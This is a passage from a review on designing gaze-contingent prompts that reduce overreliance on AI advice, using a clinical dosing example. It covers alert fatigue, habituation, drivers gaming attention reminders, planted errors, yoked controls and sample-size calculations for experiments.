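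It should be easier to enter the safer state than to leave it. Backup automation followed this principle by taking over quickly and returning control slowly. The forced condition did the opposite. It gave a distracted driver control after 1.5 seconds and made it hard to get the automation back.

Delays also reduce switching. Di Flumeri and colleagues averaged the vigilance score over 30 seconds and changed the automation only at five-minute intervals, which allowed at most eight changes in a 45-minute session. A lapse could therefore last several minutes before the system responded. That delay may be acceptable for boredom, which builds up slowly, but it is far too long when a clinician is about to click "accept".

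Neither remedy deals with a cycle in which the user's attention improves only because the work has become manual, then lapses again when the automation returns. A clinician who has to calculate a dose by hand will look at the kidney result every time. If the software counts those looks as recovered attention, it will resume filling in doses, and the clinician may go back to accepting them unchecked. The air traffic system could produce the same cycle, because it restored high automation as soon as vigilance recovered. A designer can break the cycle by having the software restore automation for a few cases at a time and track whether the clinician still checks them. If the lapses return, the software can extend the manual period, up to the end of the shift, just as Euro NCAP's lockout lasts until the end of the journey.

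## Annoyance, habituation and looking without checking

People who see the same prompt every working day may switch it off, stop noticing it or learn to satisfy it without checking anything. Most tests of gaze-contingent interfaces last no more than a few hours, too short to reveal much of this. Evidence on longer use comes mainly from drivers, hospital staff and phone users, and few of the systems they used tracked gaze.

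### How much annoyance users accept

In the command centre study, 88% of the students said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the gaze-contingent cues, and none reported any annoyance. The cues were probably easy to tolerate because they appeared only after a student had missed something and didn't require a response. A prompt that interrupts a clinician who is about to accept a dose can't be as unobtrusive. Jei and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which very noticeable cues annoyed people or made them perform worse. Forcing steps can be unpopular too. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on AI advice, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so choosing designs only by user ratings may rule out effective ones.

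Camera-based driver monitoring shows how people react to prompts in everyday use. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of cars that beep and display a message when the driver seems distracted. Among owners who used the system, 97% received at least one distraction warning in the previous 30 days, and 28% received ten or more. Although 44% of all the owners found the warnings annoying, 87% drove with the system turned on most or all of the time.

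| | Usually drive with it on | Use it sometimes, rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Find the warnings annoying | 41% | 67% |
| Find them distracting | 25% | 57% |
| Think they come too soon | 26% | 51% |
| Want the system in their next car | 75% | 39% |

The survey probably overstates the system's popularity. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed it, and 69% of respondents were over 60. Older drivers tend to be distracted less often, so they would trigger fewer warnings.

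The Subaru owners were no more tolerant than British drivers, judging by how many kept the system on for every journey. Passingham, in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, reports a survey of 1,584 car owners in which 32% said they switched off attention or drowsiness monitoring at least some of the time. Among all the Subaru owners, 54% said they had the system on for every journey and about 43% said they used it less often. The British drivers seem less tolerant only by a different measure, since just 4% of the Subaru owners with a saved driver profile had turned the system off in it.

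The Subaru owners who had turned the system off in their profile most often said that it gave too many warnings (41%) or was annoying (40%). Cox and colleagues point out that drivers who receive many warnings may be the ones who would benefit most from them. The same could happen with a prompt to verify, because a clinician who skips most checks would see it most often and have the strongest reason to disable it.

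A less intrusive signal may help. Kelley Blue Book, citing the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that drivers were more likely to leave lane departure warnings on if the car used a light or a vibration instead of a sound. This suggests that drivers tolerated the quieter warnings, but it doesn't show whether they responded to them.

Users may also want to adjust the trigger. According to The Autopian's *Study shows drivers want their cars to stop nagging them*, nearly half of the people who disliked driver monitoring in one survey complained that they couldn't change its sensitivity. Clinicians could choose between a border and a sound with little harm, but letting them lower the trigger's sensitivity would be riskier because those who check least would have the most reason to lower it.

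### How false triggers lead to ignored prompts

Of the Subaru owners who had received a distraction warning, 80% felt that they had not been distracted on at least some of those occasions. When Cox and colleagues asked what they had been doing, 52% mentioned changing lanes and 37% mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. But the car suppresses these warnings while the indicator is on, so many of the drivers changing lanes had probably not signalled, and the system is meant to detect drivers looking at the radio. Many of the warnings that seemed false to drivers were therefore correct by the system's rule. Others were probably false alarms, triggered when drivers shifted in their seat or touched their face.

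Prompts to verify would create the same disagreement. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 400 prompts concerned wrong advice, although most of the others were justified under the gaze rule. A user who checked the advice after every prompt would find nothing wrong 95% of the time, and might conclude that prompts are safe to ignore.

In the cry wolf effect, operators who receive mostly false alarms trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or less often. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most alarms are false because designers set the thresholds low to avoid missing a dangerous event. The effect doesn't always appear, though. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

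*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some hospital staff disabled alarms, and some ignored them, including alarms that could have indicated that a patient was deteriorating.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already received about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

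These are associations, and repeats could be either a cause or a result of clinicians ignoring reminders, because an ignored reminder is likely to appear again. Still, avoiding repeats has little downside if the interface counts earlier looks at results that haven't changed.

Better timing should also help. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. This is another reason to prompt clinicians when they move to accept a dose.

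An interface that targets prompts more narrowly will miss some unchecked errors. The evidence that people then take the remaining prompts more seriously is also weaker than it looks. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after irrelevant ones were removed. But removing alerts that almost everyone overrides lowers the share overridden even if nobody pays more attention to the rest. A designer should compare responses to the same kind of prompt before and after the change.

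Explaining the trigger could make justified prompts seem less arbitrary. Cox and colleagues suggest giving car buyers examples of the behaviour that sets off a warning, but they haven't tested whether this helps. In the dosing interface, the prompt could include the explanation: "You haven't looked at the kidney result from 9:20." But an explanation can also reveal how to satisfy the rule, so it is safer to tell users which evidence they missed than how many seconds they have to look at it.

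### What repetition does to a prompt

People can also stop responding to justified prompts. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. One explanation is that the brain forms a model of a warning and, when the next one seems to match, relies on the model instead of examining the new warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), studied habituation in two experiments. In the first, people viewed security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They fixated less often on warnings they had seen before, and activity in visual areas of the brain fell. Attention partly recovered overnight. But participants saw 260 warnings a day, far more than anyone would encounter at work.

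The second experiment was more realistic. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps onto their own phones from a store the researchers had built. They saw about five warnings a day, each listing the permissions an app requested. The researchers had told them to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had tested them on the list. The warning always looked the same for some students and kept changing in appearance for others.

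Students whose warning never changed and students whose warning kept changing both rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one. Varying the warning's appearance therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

Some of the decline could have been a cry wolf effect, because installing a dangerous app harmed nobody. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the students with changing warnings kept rejecting most of the dangerous apps. That is a good argument that changing the appearance helped, but it doesn't show why rejections fell in both groups.

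A gaze-contingent prompt could vary in colour, symbol or movement, but this would make the interface less consistent, and it may take longer to understand. The prompt's wording and position should therefore stay the same, so that clinicians still know where to look.

Prompts seem to resist habituation better when users have to interact with the important information. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to draw attention to the key text in a security dialog. Some were purely visual, and others briefly blocked the risky option. After seeing the dialog many times, people with a blocking design were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people with a plain dialog.

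Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues then varied the number of repetitions in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to a change in the text fell by about two-thirds as repetition increased. Some of the attention-drawing designs also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not. Participants repeated the dialog in quick succession, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of work.

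It is also uncertain how quickly a prompt loses its effect in a hospital. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no steady fall in acceptance. But they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### Why a dwell rule rewards staring

Token looking means looking at the source data only to satisfy the trigger, without checking it. A dwell rule encourages this because it counts the time the eyes spend in an area, regardless of what the user takes in. Suppose an acceptance gate requires two seconds on the kidney result. A clinician who reads the number 24 in 0.4 seconds has to keep looking for another 1.6 seconds. After a few dozen orders, the clinician will have learned that the gate opens after two seconds of looking, whether or not they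 understood the number.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Without a gate, clinicians have little reason to look at a kidney result except to learn what it is, so a look is reasonable evidence of a check. A gate weakens that evidence because clinicians also look to make the button work.

Suppose clinicians check 600 of 1,000 doses without a gate. After the hospital introduces one, the tracker records a look at the evidence for all 1,000, but in 200 of the additional 400, the clinician looks without checking. The gate has produced 200 more checks, but the records show 1,000 inspections when only 800 were genuine, and the gate's rule can't distinguish the two kinds. If managers use these records to judge staff, staff have another reason to look without checking.

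Models that classify reliance from gaze have the same problem. Their training data usually comes from people who had nothing to gain by looking in a particular place. Once a model controls an accept button, the designer needs new recordings of people using the working interface and an independent measure of whether they understood the evidence.

### How drivers learned the timing of attention reminders

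Drivers have adapted similarly to reminders based on hand monitoring. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who each used a Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. None had used partial driving automation before. In these cars, Tesla's Autopilot system used turning force on the steering wheel to infer whether the driver's hands were there, and did not track gaze.

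If Autopilot didn't detect enough force, it displayed a silent message and a flashing light. If the driver still didn't respond, it added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The researchers used video to code where drivers looked and what they did around each of 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles of driving with Autopilot on.

| Week | Alerts that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
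|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of silent reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the alerts escalated. In support of this, drivers in the fourth week took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended. Around the silent reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving.

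The drivers had a reason to avoid escalation but not to avoid the first reminder. According to Mueller and colleagues, many regular users of partial automation find reminders mildly annoying but dislike lockouts far more.

The study has no comparison group, and 12 of the 16 lockouts involved one driver. It covers only the moments around each alert, so it can't show whether drivers were more distracted over whole journeys. Greater comfort with the car could explain part of the change. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long trial of Volvo's system in which some drivers multitasked more as they grew used to it, while others were more distracted with it from the start.

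The Tesla study also shows the effect of measuring wheel movement instead of attention. In 52% of the cases with only a silent reminder and usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the alert sequence began, because the sensor needed movement as well as touch. Drivers therefore learned from the reminders to nudge the wheel, which has little to do with watching the road. IIHS's president, David Harkey, made the same point about the results. A camera that tracks gaze measures something closer to attention, but drivers can learn its time limits too.

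Silent reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the display where they appeared, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% before a reminder to 56% during it. A prompt to verify could similarly lead clinicians to read the prompt instead of the evidence, which is a reason to place it beside the kidney result.

### Gaming, adaptation and waiting for the prompt

Some users change their behaviour to suit a trigger without trying to defeat it. A clinician who knows that the interface will prompt them about kidney function may start reading that result first, partly to avoid prompts. They also check the dose, so the adaptation is harmless and probably useful. Miyamoto and colleagues designed EyeBit, their gate on web forms, to build this kind of habit.

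Deliberate gaming is different because the clinician looks at the result without intending to use it. The right response depends on why they do it. If a specialist has to keep looking at a number long after reading it, the designer should shorten the required time. If a clinician has 12 orders waiting, a stricter rule will probably lead to more looking without checking, and the hospital should reduce the workload instead.

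Other users may check only when the interface prompts them. They may respond conscientiously to every prompt, but they are likely to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that they have checked enough, so a failure to prompt them when needed leads to an omission error.

Suppose clinicians skip 400 of 1,000 checks and the trigger catches 85% of these, leaving 60 unchecked cases without a prompt. If clinicians come to rely on the prompt and skip 800 checks, the trigger leaves 120 without one. That is still far fewer than the 400 skipped without the system, if clinicians respond to the other prompts. But if the eye tracker fails for a day, they will skip 800 of every 1,000 checks that day, compared with 400 before the hospital installed it.

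The Tesla results could reflect this kind of reliance as well as deliberate timing. Drivers responded to 98% of the alerts at the silent stage. Drivers who used the reminder as their cue to return to the task would also produce frequent reminders and few escalations.

Designers can check whether people rely on the prompts by tracking how often they inspect the evidence before one appears. If they do this more often over several months, they are probably forming a useful habit. If they do it less often but still respond to prompts, they may be waiting to be prompted. Looks that end just after the required time suggest that people are trying to meet the time requirement. These measures can use department-wide totals, which avoids keeping a detailed gaze record of each person.

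One possible way to reduce reliance on prompts is to withhold them in a random share of low-risk cases and gradually increase that share if people continue to check. Some errors will then go unprompted. This approach appears to be untested for gaze-contingent prompts. The command centre study offers only an ambiguous hint that people might keep checking once the cues are gone.

### Questions, varied checks and known errors

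The most direct way to counter looking without checking is to ask about the content, for example by having the clinician type the current creatinine clearance. The evidence for this is relatively good, although it comes from security dialogs. Questions about a link's destination revealed mistakes in Lain and colleagues' experiment, and the designs that made people interact with changed text remained effective when repeated.

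The main drawback is the time the questions take, but they don't have to appear every time. If a question takes eight seconds and appears at random in 5% of acceptances, it adds an average of 0.4 seconds per dose. A gate that takes four seconds on every dose adds ten times as much. Because clinicians can't predict when the question will appear, they have some reason to read the result each time. No one appears to have tested whether occasional questions have this effect on people checking AI advice.

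A typed number also doesn't show that the clinician has considered what it means. They can copy 24 into a box and still accept the wrong dose. Answering whether the result is below the limit for twice-daily dosing requires more thought, but the question has only two possible answers, so a clinician who guesses will be right half the time.

Varying the check could make it harder to complete by routine. Users might have to report the kidney result for one order and answer a question about a drug that raises the risk of bleeding for another. Vance and colleagues tested only changes to a prompt's appearance. Varying what users have to do seems promising but remains untested as a remedy for token looking. It would also make the interface harder to learn, and the designer would have to make sure that every version was relevant to the decision.

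Mueller and colleagues suggest a related change for cars, in which the system would escalate sooner for drivers who had already triggered many reminders on the same trip, but they say this needs further testing. Gradual escalation in the dosing interface would have a similar effect. However, users whose gaze the system tracks poorly would also face more questions, so the software should exclude cases with unreliable gaze data.

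The interface can occasionally present a recommendation that its designers know is wrong. If the clinician accepts it, the software immediately reveals the error and cancels the order. This tests whether the clinician can detect an error, which no gaze rule can test. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Some indirect evidence suggests that known errors would have to be fairly frequent. In the programming experiment, participants took extra care after a visible failure, but this seemed to fade after a single correct task. Frequency alone may not be enough. More than a third of the warnings in Vance and colleagues' app store listed a dangerous permission, yet students became less careful. They received no feedback when they installed a dangerous app, whereas users can receive immediate feedback on a known error.

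A software fault could send a deliberately wrong dose to a patient, so hospitals should try planting errors in training before considering it for real orders. Staff need to know in advance that some recommendations will be deliberately wrong, but knowing this may make them trust the system less even when it is right. Some might also dismiss a real error as another test, or assume that the software will cancel any dangerous dose they accept. Clinicians who spot an error should therefore have to correct it in the same way whether or not it was planted.

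## Testing whether the interface reduces errors

Researchers can use planted errors to test an interface as well as its users, because they can count how often people accept wrong advice only if they know which advice is wrong. To do this, they can randomly assign people to different versions of the interface, give every group the same cases and compare their decisions. Nobody appears to have done this for gaze-contingent prompts on AI advice, so the experiments below come mostly from studies of reading software, simulated flight and AI advice without eye tracking. The results for the dosing interface are invented.

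### Outcomes to count

| Outcome | In the dosing example |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Share of wrong doses that clinicians accept |
| Correct advice rejected | Share of correct doses that clinicians change or refuse |
| Problems missed | Share of dangerous orders that clinicians sign when the software has raised no alert |
| Time taken | Seconds from the recommendation to the final decision, including any prompt |
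| Workload | Clinicians' ratings of how demanding the work was |

An interface could reduce acceptance of wrong advice just by making people suspicious of all advice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommended doses are wrong, and a prompt cuts the share of wrong doses that clinicians accept from 30% to 15%. They then accept 7.5 fewer wrong doses. If the prompt also raises the share of correct doses they reject from 2% to 4%, they reject 19 more correct doses, which could do more harm than the prompt prevents. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating separate rates for correct and incorrect AI advice.

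Some researchers, including Srinivasan and Thomason, instead count how often users switch from their own first answer to the AI's. This separates people the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. But answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, so it may remove some of the overreliance the prompt is supposed to reduce. A test of a working interface should therefore count final decisions.

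A test can measure missed problems only if the automation sometimes fails silently. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people watch four gauges while doing two other tasks. When a gauge drifted too far, software normally lit a red warning and corrected it. Sometimes no warning came, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard post-task questionnaire.

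The table of outcomes should not include increases in how much people look at the evidence. An acceptance gate forces people to look, so an increase shows only that the gate is doing this. Javed and Shehab acknowledge this about their own gate, so they also tested whether people could identify the permissions. People may even look less when an interface helps. In the command centre study by Jei and colleagues, students spent a median of 13 seconds looking at the convoy's health with the cues and 19 seconds without them, possibly because the convoy was in less trouble. Gaze records can still help explain an outcome, for instance by showing whether people who accepted a wrong dose had looked at the kidney result.

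### Comparisons that isolate the value of gaze

Comparing the interface against no intervention shows whether the interface as a whole reduces errors, but not whether it needs an eye tracker to do so. Adding three more groups helps to test that.

- **Fixed delay.** The accept button pauses for as long as the gaze-contingent response usually takes, which tests whether extra time alone is enough.
- **Always-on cue.** Everyone gets the same prompt on every case, at the moment they move to accept. This needs no eye tracker.
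- **Copied timing.** Each person has a partner in the gaze group and gets prompts on the same cases as the partner, regardless of where they themselves have looked. Researchers call this a yoked control. It keeps the number and wording of the prompts the same and removes only their link to the user's own gaze.

These are invented results for two interfaces, with the share of wrong doses accepted in each group:

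| Group | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30% | 30% |
| Fixed delay | 28% | 16% |
| Copied timing | 24% | 15% |
| Always-on cue | 14% | 15% |
| Gaze-contingent prompt | 15% | 15% |

A test with only the first and last groups would show that the prompt halves errors in both interfaces. But in interface B, prompts at copied times reduce errors just as much, so the eye tracker provides no extra benefit. Without the fixed-delay group, the designer might still build a prompt system for B, even though a short pause would reduce errors almost as much.

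In interface A, prompts at copied times reduce acceptance by six percentage points, and tying them to the user's own gaze reduces it by another nine. If the designer left out the copied-timing group and compared the gaze-based prompt only with the delay, gaze would seem to reduce acceptance by 13 points. Without the always-on group, the designer would miss that prompting everyone prevents as many errors without a camera. The reason to use gaze in interface A is therefore that it interrupts users less often.

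Giving both groups equal delays is harder than it seems. Javed and Shehab's gate must often have delayed people for longer than the fixed wait they compared it with. Researchers could instead give each person in the comparison group the same delays as a partner in the gaze group.

The always-on group is worth including even if it seems sure to annoy people. Ratwani and Trafton argue that users would come to ignore a constant cue, but they did not test one. Srinivasan and Thomason included such a group in an experiment without eye tracking. When users reported high trust in the AI, the software gave reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance in those cases by 10–23%. Giving reasons every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, high-trust users did worse than with no reasons. The experiment had no copied-timing group, so it is unclear whether the targeted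 version did better because it chose the right moments or because it appeared less often.

### What copied timing has revealed

The closest gaze-based example comes from a study of reading. Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, had students read about 6,500 words on soap bubbles while software estimated from their gaze whether their minds were wandering. If their minds seemed to be wandering, the software asked them to explain what they had just read, and sent them back to the text if the explanation was poor. Each student in a second group was paired with one in the first and got the same questions at the same points. The researchers chose this control because answering questions helps people remember a text, so comparison with a group that got no questions would have overstated the benefit of the gaze trigger.

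Among the 35 pairs who finished, the groups did equally well on a test straight after reading. A week later, the difference across all test questions was still not significant. Mills and colleagues then dropped questions about passages that came before the first prompt, because both groups had read those passages under identical conditions. On the remaining questions, the gaze group got 58% of the factual ones right and the copied-timing group 52% (p = 0.031). On those that required an inference, the scores were 45% and 39% (p = 0.040).

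Dropping those questions was reasonable, but researchers should commit to such a choice before they see the results. The comparison is also flawed because students in the copied-timing group had to reread whenever their partner did, even if their own explanation was good. The gaze group's advantage could therefore come from rereading when they needed to, rather than from eye tracking. A better control would copy only the timing of the prompt and let everything after it depend on the user's own response.

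In *Zone Out No More*, D'Mello, Mills and colleagues tested an earlier version of the system on 104 people. The gaze and copied-timing groups had similar overall scores.

Results are mixed for automation that responds to brain activity, too. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic according to each person's EEG. People in this group made smaller tracking errors and reported less workload than those whose switches were random or copied from another participant. Bailey and colleagues tested a similar system against copied switches and found no significant difference in performance or workload. But people with the EEG-driven system caught 87% of the automation's silent failures, compared with 77% for the others, and with only 36 people in the analysis, the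 experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

For the dosing interface, the trigger should also run silently in the copied-timing group to record how often a copied prompt happens to follow a skipped check. Clinicians may all tend to skip the same checks, such as those for a routine dose late in a list. If 85% of prompts in the gaze group and 75% in the copied-timing group follow a skipped check, the groups are receiving nearly the same treatment. Giving the two partners their cases in different orders would widen the gap between these percentages.

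### How many people the test needs

Suppose each person sees one planted error, and the researchers want to detect a fall in acceptance from 30% to 15%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the fall is real, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

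Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives (1.157 + 0.488)² / 0.0225, or about 121 people per group. With 20 per group, the size of Javed and Shehab's first experiment, the chance of detecting the same fall is about 20%.

A study with all five groups would require 605 people, which is still too few for the most informative comparison. Distinguishing 24% with copied timing from 15% with gaze, as in interface A, requires about 300 people per group. Researchers with a limited budget may do better to drop groups than to make every group too small. If a click log or a fixed delay has already failed, the most useful groups to keep are no intervention, copied timing and gaze.

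Planting more errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because people who accept one wrong dose tend to accept others. The correlation between two decisions by one person, ρ, is 0 if accepting one wrong dose doesn't help predict whether the person will accept the next, and 1 if each person accepts either all the wrong doses or none. With m planted errors per person, the number of people needed is 121 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

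| Planted errors per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | People per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | 67 | 79 |
| 5 | 34 | 54 |
| 10 | 23 | 45 |

At the higher correlation, the first four extra errors reduce the number of people needed per group by 67, and the next five reduce it by only nine more. The analysis also has to account for the correlation. If twenty people each judge ten wrong doses, their 200 decisions provide only about as much information as 54 independent ones at ρ = 0.3. To account for this, Srinivasan and Thomason used a clustered bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole people instead of single decisions. When timing is copied, the analysis also has to treat partners as linked, as Mills and colleagues did.

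### How planted errors change trust

Planting errors in the recommendations takes far less work than relying on natural ones, but people who notice planted errors trust the aid less. If 1% of recommended doses are wrong, independent reviewers would have to check about 24,200 recommendations to find 121 natural errors for each of two groups.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI tool's errors affected reliance among 577 people. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, so choosing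 subtler mistakes may not protect trust once people know about them.

In a test of prompts, this effect can bias the comparison. If the prompts work, people in the gaze group will notice more of the planted errors, trust the aid less and check later doses more carefully. Some of the difference between the groups will then come from lost trust, which wouldn't occur as much in a hospital where errors are rare. This problem doesn't affect results for the first planted error, so researchers should report them separately. They can also wait until the end to tell people which advice was wrong, although people will still discover some errors before then.

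### Realistic error rates

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Bailey and colleagues' second experiment showed the same pattern with automation. People caught 91% of silent failures when the software failed 35% of the time and 80% when it failed 10% of the time.

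A test in which half the advice is wrong will make people unusually alert and may leave the prompts little to improve. The mix of practice cases matters too. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the share among the items that gave people feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback items were cancerous. A training session with many wrong doses could similarly make clinicians more careful in the test than they would be at work.

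Testing with realistic error rates takes a long time. If 5% of the recommended doses are wrong, a clinician has to judge 100 doses to encounter five errors, which takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. If 1% are wrong, the clinician has to judge 500, which takes more than four hours.

### Who takes part, and in what order

Testing each person both with and without prompts requires fewer people, but practice can distort the comparison, as it may have done in the command centre study. Jei and colleagues therefore recommend assigning each person to one condition. The groups must still be comparable. If researchers exclude people whose eyes the tracker can't follow, but only from the gaze group, that group may end up with fewer glasses wearers, who may also be older and more experienced. It is better to calibrate the tracker for everyone before assigning groups, and to report how many people could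 not use it.

Students are easier to recruit than clinicians, but they may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong dose after looking at the right number, so a prompt that works with experts could fail with students. Experts may also check more without prompting, which leaves less room for improvement. If they accept 15% of wrong doses and the prompt halves that, detecting the difference takes about 280 people per group instead of 121. Srinivasan and Thomason could recruit only 20 doctors per group for their diagnosis experiment. A sensible compromise is to refine the prompt with students and save the experts for the final comparison.

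### Testing over months, and after the prompts stop

A test that runs for several weeks can use a realistic error rate and still give users time to habituate to the prompts. Suppose clinicians work through 100 simulated orders a week for 12 weeks. One order each week has a wrong dose, and the prompts stop after week eight. A control group never sees prompts and accepts about 30% of the wrong doses throughout.

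If the gaze group accepts 15% in the first two weeks and 25% in weeks seven and eight, most of the benefit has worn off. A one-day experiment would have shown only the halving. The last four weeks show how the prompts have affected clinicians' habits. Acceptance of 20% would suggest that clinicians had learned to check for themselves, while 45% would suggest that they had come to depend on the prompts. The control group has to continue to the end, because its members also gain experience and may become more or less careful.

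### How the tested systems compare

The third column of this table shows whether the comparison separates the contribution of gaze (or of brain activity, in the air traffic system) from the other effects of the response.

| System | Main outcome | Isolates the trigger | Participants | Weeks of use | Tested after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on permission dialogs (Javed and Shehab) | Permissions identified, dangerous requests refused | Partly, with a fixed wait | 105 volunteers | No | No |
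| Arrow for forgotten steps (Ratwani and Trafton) | Steps forgotten | No | 30 students | No | No |
| Command centre cues (Jei and colleagues) | Mission score | No | 25 military students | No | Partly |
| Spoken cockpit alarms (FETA) | Attention to instruments | No | 5 airline pilots | No | No |
| Adaptive air traffic control (Di Flumeri and colleagues) | Brain activity and gaze | No | 14 controllers | No | No |
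| Reading assistant (Danry and colleagues) | Recall and understanding | Yes, with an assistant that lacked gaze data | 36 readers | No | No |
| Eye-Mind Reader (Mills and colleagues) | Comprehension, at once and a week later | Partly, with copied timing | 70 students | No | No |
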